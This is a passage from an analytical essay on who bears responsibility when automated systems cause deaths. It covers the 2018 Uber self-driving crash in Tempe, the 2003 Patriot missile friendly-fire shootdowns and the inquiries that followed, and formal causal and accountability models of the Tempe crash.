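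The defense account conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB. People can misremember the moments before a traumatic event, but a jury might have wondered why her story had changed. The letter does not give the times of those messages or of any replies, which would help to check the account.

It is hard to be confident in either account on the published evidence. Reading messages for several seconds at a time is dangerous whoever sends them, but two rules make it matter which account is true. Arizona's traffic law forbids a person who is driving to view a television image, so if she only listened, she may not have broken that rule. If Uber expected her to read Slack in a moving car, it was asking her to do something its own phone policy largely prohibited, and she was trying to do two incompatible parts of her job.

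### No court cleared Uber

As far as the public record shows, no court found Vasquez solely liable or cleared Uber, although some accounts, including some in academic papers, state that a court did both. Uber's supposed clearance was Polk's letter, in which a prosecutor decided not to bring charges. No judge or jury considered the evidence against the company, so it was neither acquitted nor found to have acted properly.

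Uber reached a private civil settlement with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, according to Kratter and Morrison, or two weeks after it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix. The defense lawyers suspected that Uber settled so quickly to keep damaging documents out of a lawsuit. That is possible, but Uber might also have settled to compensate the family or to limit bad publicity. The settlement produced no ruling on who was at fault.

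Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor told the state transportation department to suspend Uber's permission to test self-driving cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber shut down its Arizona testing program soon afterward. The suspension was an executive decision rather than a court order.

Vasquez's conviction settled only her own criminal guilt. Uber was not a defendant in her case, and Judge Garbarino did not have to decide how much the company had contributed to the crash. Gizmodo therefore overstated the significance of her plea when it reported that it "puts to rest a lengthy debate" over responsibility and that the human was to blame. Vasquez is the only person convicted, but her guilt does not reduce or rule out anyone else's responsibility.

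### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Many people see this case as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may wrongly hold a human responsible for the behavior of an automated system over which that person had limited control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In the moral version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

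A "liability sink" is a similar idea about the law. Tom Lawton and colleagues applied the term to doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They worried that a doctor who relies on an AI system's recommendation could be legally liable for the system's errors, despite having little influence over how it made the recommendation.

Much of the Tempe case fits Elish's description. ATG designed the software, disabled Volvo's braking, removed the second person and rarely checked the cabin cameras, yet the criminal case and much of the publicity were about the employee in the driver's seat. Kratter and Morrison listed 14 news stories about the claim that she had been watching *The Voice*. They attributed some of the attention to her being a transgender woman with an alleged criminal record.

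The liability sink fits less well, at least on the civil side. Vasquez absorbed the criminal liability, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family and took on at least some of the financial cost.

There is a good case that Vasquez was not a crumple zone. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators struggled with confusing instrument readings. Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking through the windshield. The brake and steering wheel worked, and she could have taken control at any time. The company had told her not to use a phone, and she had completed weeks of training in supervising the car. On this view, she had the control that Elish's victims lack and voluntarily gave it up.

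This argument is stronger if Vasquez was watching television than if she was reading messages that her employer expected her to read. In either case, it depends on how attentive a person can be expected to stay for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself. But even if she deserved her conviction, that does not explain why she was the only one charged. A company can be at fault for relying on a single safeguard that it had reason to think would fail, and the person who was that safeguard can be at fault too.

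## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what the inquiries found

No member of a Patriot crew is known to have stood trial, so there is no court record to compare with the one from Tempe. The evidence comes from military inquiries, which the public has mostly seen as summaries. Those summaries explain fairly well how a crew came to shoot down the British Tornado. They are less clear about the Navy F/A-18, and an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns later gave a different account of what set off that launch.

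### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position, and shows it as an icon on the operators' map display. The computer classifies each track by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

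Two soldiers sit at the consoles in the van. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli's (2004) slides for an MIT course, the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while the tactical control assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. Friendly tracks are green, unknown ones amber and hostile ones red. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a vice president of Raytheon, the main contractor, said that in heavy fighting both soldiers have the same display and confirm targets together. The second soldier may catch the first one's mistake, but if the computer has misclassified a track, they both see the same wrong symbol.

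A tactical director at the battalion's command center supervises several batteries. An Air Force authority above the battalion normally gives permission to engage, but in March 2003 a battery could fire in self-defense without it.

Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the target, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the data. He gives flight times of 3 to 4 minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and 6 to 7 minutes for another. These rough figures from open sources suggest that a crew facing a real missile could not deliberate for long.

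*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two engagement modes. The battery fires only if an operator authorizes it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. These modes roughly match levels five and six of Sheridan's scale. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, crews had official guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because the steps in shooting down a ballistic missile are too fast and complex for a person to control each one.

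By 2003, ballistic missiles were Patriot's main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Batteries could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The crews who shot down the two jets thought they were firing at missiles.

### The RAF Tornado

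The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of the first shootdown. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator instantly. The missile hit at 2:48 a.m. on March 23 in Kuwait, when it was still March 22 in Greenwich Mean Time, so both dates appear in the records.

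The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defense without an order from outside the battery.

The crew had several possible ways to discover the mistake:

| Possible check | What happened |
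|---|---|
| Mode 4, an encrypted IFF code | The battery's equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply |
| Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| The battalion's wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The track's earlier path | Operators could call it up, but no public account establishes whether this crew did |
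| Waiting | The computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed |

The battery could reach the battalion by radio through a neighboring battery, which had full voice and data links, but the crew could not see the other aircraft in the area on their own screen. According to an article for The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado had a working IFF. A crew who knew two aircraft were coming home together might have wondered why only one was replying.

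The Tornado's earlier path might also have helped. McCarthy's MIT thesis on the incident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), gives an approximate timeline in which the battery detected the Tornado as it returned to Kuwaiti airspace but classified it as a missile only when it began to descend. If so, the crew had a record of an object that had been flying like an aircraft, though they would still have needed to think of looking for it.

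Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British board of inquiry put it at about a minute. The Cove gives the same figure and adds that three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds, though Hawley may have meant a shorter part of the process. The British figure seems more reliable, because it comes from an inquiry into this incident that had the witness statements, while Hawley mentions his in passing. The difference matters because a minute leaves time for a radio call, while 10 seconds leaves time for little more than accepting or rejecting what is on the screen.

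The battery's mode is also unclear. Bertuccelli notes that some believe the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence did not specify a mode, but it described the crew deciding to engage and launching the missile, which sounds more like semi-automatic mode.

### The US F-16

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one. The Los Angeles Times dated the incident to March 24, but *Machine Failing* (Bertuccelli and Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, dates it to March 25.

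There is no good public account of what the battery crew's screen showed, whether they queried the F-16's IFF, how long they had, or whether anyone had ordered them to engage. The Los Angeles Times reported that the radar locked on in preparation for firing, but a lock does not establish that someone had decided to shoot.

The pilot's reasoning is somewhat easier to reconstruct. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot probably knew that a missile battery's radar was tracking him but may have believed the battery was Iraqi. The Defense Science Board also described the incident as an aircraft firing on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system." Fox News counted it among the times Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, which may also be right.

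Coyle's view that the pilot had done the right thing is plausible, but the crew who shot down the Tornado could offer much the same defense. They also had a warning that something was about to hit them and little time to check it. Their fear of anti-radiation missiles had some basis too, since an American pilot hit a Patriot battery with one that week.

### Lt. White's F/A-18

On April 2, Lt. Nathan White was near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official account from US Central Command, which ran the war.

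One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, the operators of a second battery, closer to the front, detected it and decided it was heading for them and the unit they were defending. With each report, the operators became more confident that the missile was real. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's published summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

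Three groups of operators agreed, but probably not independently. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and computer, which could easily make the same mistake twice, and the first battery had already told the command center what it thought it was seeing.

Hawley's 2017 account differs. After the Tornado shootdown, he writes, the Army had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders a second look at each target. On April 2, when a ballistic missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under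 pressure.

If this is right, perhaps nobody decided to shoot. Under the standby rule, the operators could safely do nothing, but after the order to get ready, someone would have had to act to prevent the launch. The director thought there was still a decision to make.

Hawley's account is worth taking seriously because he led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, whose staff read documents from the official inquiries, and he later discussed the findings with the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that military investigators found that soldiers had violated standard procedures involving the launch. But Hawley was writing a mostly personal history 14 years later, and he cites no document for the order. In his preface to Hawley's paper, the defense analyst Paul Scharre blames a complex mix of human and machine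 failures and does not mention the order.

The two versions of the order may be compatible. Hawley calls the instruction "tantamount to an order to engage," so Central Command may have described the same words by their effect. The two accounts of the track are harder to reconcile. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track where there was no object. The Patriot missile, a PAC-3 with its own target seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley's 2007 report had described the aircraft as misclassified, which is closer to the official version.

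This affects what the crew could have checked. If they were tracking White's aircraft, an IFF query might have revealed the mistake. If the track matched no real object, a query would have received no reply even if his transponder was working, which is also what they would expect from a missile.

False tracks were a known problem. Bertuccelli mentions reports of them from the 1991 war and notes that the console simulators did not train operators to handle them. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death.

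No public account gives the time available to decide whether to launch. There was at least a short period after the launch when someone could have aborted the missile, and the only recommendation to reprimand anyone was based on this.

### The British board of inquiry

The RAF board investigated the Tornado shootdown in parallel with the US Army and had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. It identified eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, its route planning, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

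The board was most definite about the Tornado's transponder, finding that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground crew had found the IFF working before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. It ruled out the navigator having switched the equipment off.

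The Tornado's crew therefore did not know about the fault either, so they had no reason to follow the procedures for returning with a broken IFF. If both crews had known about the fault, the aircraft would have been saved.

The missing Mode 1 codes are a weaker explanation. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, and suspected that the battery's poor communications had made them hard to get. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have answered either a Mode 1 or a Mode 4 query.

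The classification criteria are a better target for criticism. They were based on features of anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also pointed out that planners could have considered the batteries' positions when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft. ZG710 was following those procedures when it flew toward the battery.

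The board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but that those rules were not robust enough to prevent a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft in self-defense. These findings shift blame away from the crew and toward the people who wrote and approved the rules.

The board made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added several more. One was that every aircraft should answer an IFF query from a control authority after takeoff. Another was to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning worked in every kind of IFF failure.

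An unsigned appeal for witnesses, posted below the article on The Cove, alleges that engineers knew of persistent IFF faults before ZG710 deployed. If true, this would place some of the responsibility on the British side before the flight. But the appeal is weak evidence because it names no witnesses and reproduces no documents.

### Central Command and the Army board

Central Command announced its conclusions about the Tornado in May 2004. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed existing procedures and rules, and that no one had been charged or disciplined. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder.

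That is consistent with the British findings but much narrower. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed, then asked why an aircraft sending no transponder signal should look like an incoming missile and why the crew were so quick to believe it was one. A finding that the crew were not negligent does not answer either question.

Central Command's findings on the F/A-18 came out that December, more than 20 months after White's death. A spokeswoman said disciplinary action was not warranted, even though the investigators had found violations of launch procedure.

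According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry had been harsher. It recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director because, in its view, the evidence after the launch had been enough to abort the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He has a point, since evidence that looks sufficient to a board with months to study it may be hard to recognize in a few seconds. But the board could still be right, depending on what was on the director's screen and how clearly it contradicted the missile track. Neither the board's evidence nor its full reasoning is public.

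The same board also criticized the Army's training. In passages Hawley quotes, it complained of "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. These criticisms make it harder to blame the failure to abort entirely on the director.

### The Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and judged the missile defense a substantial success, since batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and none of the missiles did any damage. It warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. It identified three general shortfalls.

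The first was Mode 4, which "performed very poorly." Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the panel was puzzled that no one had found the resolve to fix it. The second was that Patriot and other air-defense systems shared information poorly. The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case because its communications equipment was missing, but the panel thought any Patriot battery could be "very much alone."

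The third shortfall was that Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software. The panel accepted that this would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, though, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 flights to each missile.

With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low error rate is dangerous. Patriot shot down two jets, or one for every 20,500 coalition flights. A system that almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile could still be wrong in a sizable share of the cases where it fired.

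The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also proposed safe return corridors for aircraft, which would not depend on a crew making the right decision within a minute.

### The Army Research Laboratory and the 18 percent figure

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot units had got into this position. He was worried about a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation." The laboratory's team reviewed inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They did not retrace the crews' actions step by step, because the official boards had already done that.

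The laboratory's report gives a fratricide rate of 18 percent, or two out of 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. Ding gives 25 percent, or three out of 12, because he includes the F-16. That seems a mistake if the figure is meant to measure how often Patriot fired on its own side, since no Patriot fired at the F-16.

The 18 percent is the share of Patriot engagements that hit the wrong target, and with only 11 engagements, one more or one fewer mistake would change it a lot. It is also easy to confuse with the chance that Patriot would shoot down a passing friendly aircraft, which was tiny.

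The 11 engagements also don't justify trusting every kind of classification equally. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado, so US crews had no successes in this war to justify trusting that classification.

Hawley's report traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated most of the work and left operators to handle whatever the computer could not, without establishing what that would involve or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers never fully fixed the problem, and crew training did not include warnings about it.

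After the apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, Patriot units had developed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained mainly to carry out routines correctly, so they had little practice at noticing when the computer was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the van and the command center. Hawley concludes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated, even with somebody at the console.

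Hawley had a stake in the matter, because he had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. But the British board, which had no such stake, also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about their training.

A later test also supports his argument. In 2006, the laboratory observed soldiers using updated Patriot software meant to address many of the problems from Iraq. Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent." Different soldiers were making similar mistakes three years later, which suggests that the 2003 crews were not unusually careless.

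This kind of trust differs from the complacency in Tempe. ATG told its operators to watch the road because the car might fail, and one of them stopped watching. The Patriot crews were at their consoles, acting on displays that their organization had taught them to trust.

Ding looks further back, to how the Army bought Patriot's software. In 1985, Raytheon won a contract to modernize it and followed a "waterfall" process, in which soldiers could test the result only when development was nearly complete and the basic design was hard to change. Ding relies on Hawley for much of this account, so it does not independently confirm Hawley's. It also explains less about what happened after the problems came to light, since the Army could have warned its crews about misclassified tracks without rewriting any software.

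### Objections and consequences

Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, thought the second shootdown was less excusable than the first. He told the Los Angeles Times that the military should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was shooting at planes. If Hawley is right about the standby rule, the Army did respond to the Tornado shootdown, but it left the batteries in automatic mode. Standing Patriot down completely would have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles, so the realistic alternative was probably a tighter restriction on firing.

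Coyle asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when no Iraqi aircraft were flying, and the MIT physicist Theodore Postol made a similar argument. This does not work as a criticism of the crews, because the operators thought they were shooting at missiles. Coyle's stronger point was that if Patriot could not distinguish a missile from an airplane, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

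He repeated some of his criticisms after the Defense Science Board published its summary. He told SpaceNews that commanders should have told crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them, and that operators could have had more say without slowing the decision much. A Raytheon spokesman replied that the panel's report confirmed the system had performed as designed, which is a weak defense if the design was part of the problem. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war.

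After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction caused no apparent harm.

The documented consequences for individuals were slight. Central Command reported no charges or discipline over the Tornado and planned none over the F/A-18. Hawley does not record whether the tactical director ever received the recommended reprimand. A reprimand would not necessarily contradict Central Command's statement, since the US Army can issue one as an administrative measure rather than a punishment.

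White's father, Dennis, did not want the soldiers punished. He had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, and he told The Washington Post that he knew what the pressures of combat could do and did not hold the soldiers responsible.

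## Causal and role models of the Tempe crash

Several researchers have built formal models of the Tempe crash. Some models trace which events caused Herzberg's death, and others map which people and organizations had which tasks. Both kinds have an advantage over a verdict in prose because a reader can find and change the assumption that produced an answer.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. As Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, the exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the endogenous ones. The exogenous values together make up the context. If no variable affects itself through a loop, the context and the equations determine the value of every endogenous variable.

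To work out what would have happened otherwise, the analyst intervenes on a variable by deleting its equation, setting the variable to a chosen value, and recalculating whatever depends on it. Suppose that, in one equation, a car brakes whenever its software detects a pedestrian. Intervening to apply the brake slows the car but does not change whether the software detects the pedestrian.

The but-for test is the simplest use of an intervention. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if changing the event would have prevented the outcome. The test misses a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause even though it broke the bottle.

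Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" to handle such cases. The cause and the outcome must both have happened. The outcome must depend on the cause, though it may do so only when the analyst holds certain other variables at particular values. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" does not qualify.

The condition about dependence has gone through three versions. The original lets the analyst imagine changes to other facts, such as Billy not throwing, with a restriction that stops Billy's throw from also counting as a cause. The 2015 version lets the analyst only hold other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so the analyst keeps that fixed, removes Suzy's throw, and finds the bottle intact. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so the versions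 can differ only about events that fail the but-for test. He claims only that a definition can prove useful, not that any version is the right one.

### A small model of the crash

A toy model, which does not come from the literature, shows how this works for Tempe. Let O be 1 if the operator brakes in time, A be 1 if the car brakes automatically in time, and H be 1 if Herzberg dies. In the actual context, O and A are both 0. If either kind of braking would have saved her, the equation is:

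H = 1 if O = 0 and A = 0; otherwise H = 0.

Setting O to 1 and leaving A unchanged changes H to 0, so the operator's failure to brake is a but-for cause of the death. By the same reasoning, the lack of automatic braking is also a but-for cause.

That answer is only yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, the result already depends on each winning vote, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

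In the toy model, k is 0 for both failures, so both have a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total. If a second person in the car would also have prevented the death, ATG's decision to remove that person would have a degree of 1 too, and the other degrees would not fall.

The degrees do change with the equation:

| What would have saved Herzberg | Operator's failure to brake | Missing automatic braking |
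|---|---|---|
| Either kind of braking alone | 1 | 1 |
| Only both kinds together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Automatic braking, or the operator braking after a timely alert | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the operator's braking | 1 | 0 |

The record fits the top row best, because the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had time to respond, and automatic braking usually avoided the collision in Volvo's simulations. In the three variations where the car still hit Herzberg, it was moving slowly enough that she would probably have survived. But if the harm is defined as the collision rather than her death, those three variations fit the bottom row, and the degree for the missing automatic braking drops from 1 to 0.

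The row with the alert is for readers who think that people supervising a reliable car need prompting. In that row, the missing alert also has a degree of 1/2. Where the two kinds of braking would have worked only together, the 2015 definition treats the two failures as a single joint cause, and neither is a cause by itself.

The result depends on the choice of variables as much as on the equations. A model that included Herzberg's decision to cross there would give that decision a degree of 1 as well, because she would have lived if she had not crossed. This degree does not distinguish a pedestrian's ordinary mistake from a professional's serious breach of duty.

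Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But people also care about intentions and what else someone could have done. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave both factors out, though they say moral questions require them.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a more technical objection, that the degree depends only on the smallest group of changes that would have prevented the crash. Suppose the car could not brake by itself, and the operator would have braked in time only if prompted by an alert or by a colleague in the passenger seat. The operator, the alert and the colleague all get 1/2, even though the operator is needed in both cases and the other two can replace each other.

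The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, which *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes as a measure of each agent's influence on a joint outcome. The analyst adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and finds the share of orders in which adding each party saves Herzberg. That share is 2/3 for the operator and 1/6 each for the alert and the colleague.

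Because these numbers are shares of a total, they are useful for comparing parties within one model but less useful for comparing models. The operator and the automatic braking each get half if either kind of braking would have been enough, and also if both were needed. Chockler and Halpern's degree differs between these two cases. Neither the shares nor the degree measures fault. The operator's share of 2/3 reflects how much depended on her, which was partly ATG's doing.

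### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that the analyst knows all the relevant facts. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame for an agent who is uncertain about those facts. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. For a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug, Chockler and Halpern suggest that it may be better to assess blame using what the doctor should have believed than what he did believe.

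Suppose the operator in Tempe should have estimated a one-in-a-million chance that her next glance down would cause a death. Her degree of blame for that glance would then be one in a million. This seems far too low, partly because it covers only one glance out of many, and partly because the measure doesn't account for how bad a death is.

The measure is more useful for comparing her with ATG. The company's decision to switch off Volvo's braking applied to every trip, so ATG should have thought it much more likely that this would eventually lead to a death. ATG could therefore have a higher degree of blame for a death during testing than she has for a single glance, though any figures would be guesses.

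### Kacianka and Pretschner's accountability models

The earliest published model is in Kacianka and Pretschner's *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). They wrote before the official findings and filled the gaps with assumptions. They list the car's components, the people and companies answerable for them, the events, and the records of those events. In their model, a person or company is responsible for a component if it is informed about the component and can take some action that could correct it.

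This is close to requiring both knowledge and control, but the model has no rule for when someone must be informed. The driver counts as informed about the car because she could later testify that it hit Herzberg, even though by then she could no longer use that knowledge to prevent the crash.

The model compares three notions of accountability. The first, from psychology, requires only that someone might evaluate what a component did. Both the car's chassis and its software meet this requirement, so it doesn't single anyone out. The second, a definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, requires an agent to answer to someone who can demand an explanation and impose sanctions. In the model's version of this definition, the driver is accountable for the chassis and Uber for the software. Under the third, a management scheme called RACI ("responsible, accountable, consult, inform"),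 Uber is accountable for the collision. Volvo appears in the model as the company that configured the chassis, but none of the three notions assigns it any accountability.

The RACI result depends on an assumption from early news coverage that Uber had fitted too few lidar sensors to detect Herzberg. The NTSB later found that the lidar had detected her. Uber might still be accountable under RACI, but the reason would be that its software failed to predict her path.

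Kacianka and Pretschner admit a more basic problem with their model, which assumes that the driver could always have braked in time. This "tacitly ignores" that she would first have had to detect Herzberg. They doubt that people can monitor a car for hours and still react within a split second. If only the lidar detected Herzberg, they say, the driver could not have done anything and is therefore no longer accountable under Lindberg's definition.

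That correction seems to go too far. The driver had a clear view and a working brake, and she did not see Herzberg because she was looking down. The model records only that she did not detect anyone, so it cannot distinguish a driver who could not see from one who was not looking.

In the model in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020), Uber hires and trains the driver, Uber's experts write the manuals, and the driver starts the car. The paper asks whether the accident would have happened if she had not started the car. It concludes that she is on a direct path to the accident, but that the model does not unambiguously determine accountability. This is unsurprising, because starting a car is a but-for cause of almost any crash on that trip, including one that nobody in the car could have avoided.

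The most detailed causal model is by Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, again with Pretschner. It has seven variables, each either true or false, covering Uber, Volvo, the driver, Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brake, the evasive maneuver and the collision. The paper compares three ways to design the car:

- If the driver can take over directly, the car avoids the pedestrian when the driver, the software or the emergency brake acts. Both Uber and the driver are candidates for accountability, and the model cannot choose between them.
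- If the driver's input goes through the software, the result is similarly unclear.
- If the driver has no influence on the car, she cannot be a cause of the collision, so she cannot be accountable for it.

The paper rules out Volvo's responsibility in all three designs because Uber could disable Volvo's brake. It finds responsibility clearest in the design without a driver, since only Uber remains. It also remarks that the other designs might appeal in practice because a human in the loop allows the system to make mistakes "without clear accountability of the manufacturer". This describes something very close to Elish's moral crumple zone as a design option.

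The equations have a flaw that affects the verdict on Volvo. They use a single variable to represent both Uber disabling Volvo's brake and Uber's software acting. When the variable is true, both happen and the car avoids the pedestrian; when it is false, the software does nothing, but Volvo's brake is available. The model therefore cannot represent what happened in Tempe, where Uber had disabled the brake and its own software also failed to act in time.

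In the paper's worked example of the crash, the variables for Uber, Volvo and the driver are all false. Changing Volvo's variable to true would then prevent the collision, so by the paper's own equations Volvo is a but-for cause. (The printed calculation of what would have happened if Uber had acted also shows the driver taking action, although she should not be, but this does not change its answer.)

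Giving Uber's decision to disable the brake its own variable easily repairs the flaw. Volvo's brake then works only if Volvo supplied it and Uber left it on. In the actual context, Volvo supplied the brake, Uber disabled it, the software did not act in time, and neither did the driver. Assuming the brake would have worked, changing any of the last three facts prevents the collision, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Supplying the brake has a degree of 0, since removing it could never have helped. The paper was therefore probably right about Volvo, even though its equations do not support the conclusion. The repaired model also includes two separate failures by Uber and one by the driver, which a single variable for Uber had hidden.

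Later causal work on self-driving cars has been more cautious about blame. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) applies the but-for test to a hypothetical collision between an overtaking car and an accelerating one. It finds that both drivers' actions were necessary for the collision, but explicitly does not assess how culpable each driver was.

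### The role model by Ryan and colleagues

A causal model can show that ATG's decisions mattered without showing which tasks ATG had neglected. Ryan and colleagues instead start with the tasks, using diagrams that contain actors (AI systems, individuals and institutions), what those actors do or fail to do, and resources such as a collision warning. Labeled arrows show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses which resource, and who is subordinate to whom.

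The analyst first draws the roles as they stood before the accident, then reviews each task using prompts adapted from industrial safety analysis, such as "insufficient", "missing", "late", "overloaded" and "misassigned". In the Tempe diagram, the ADS's task of warning about a collision becomes a late warning, and its arrow now represents a causal contribution instead of a task.

Ryan and colleagues took their findings mainly from the NTSB report and a study of the organization by Carl Macrae. Their table, slightly condensed, is as follows:

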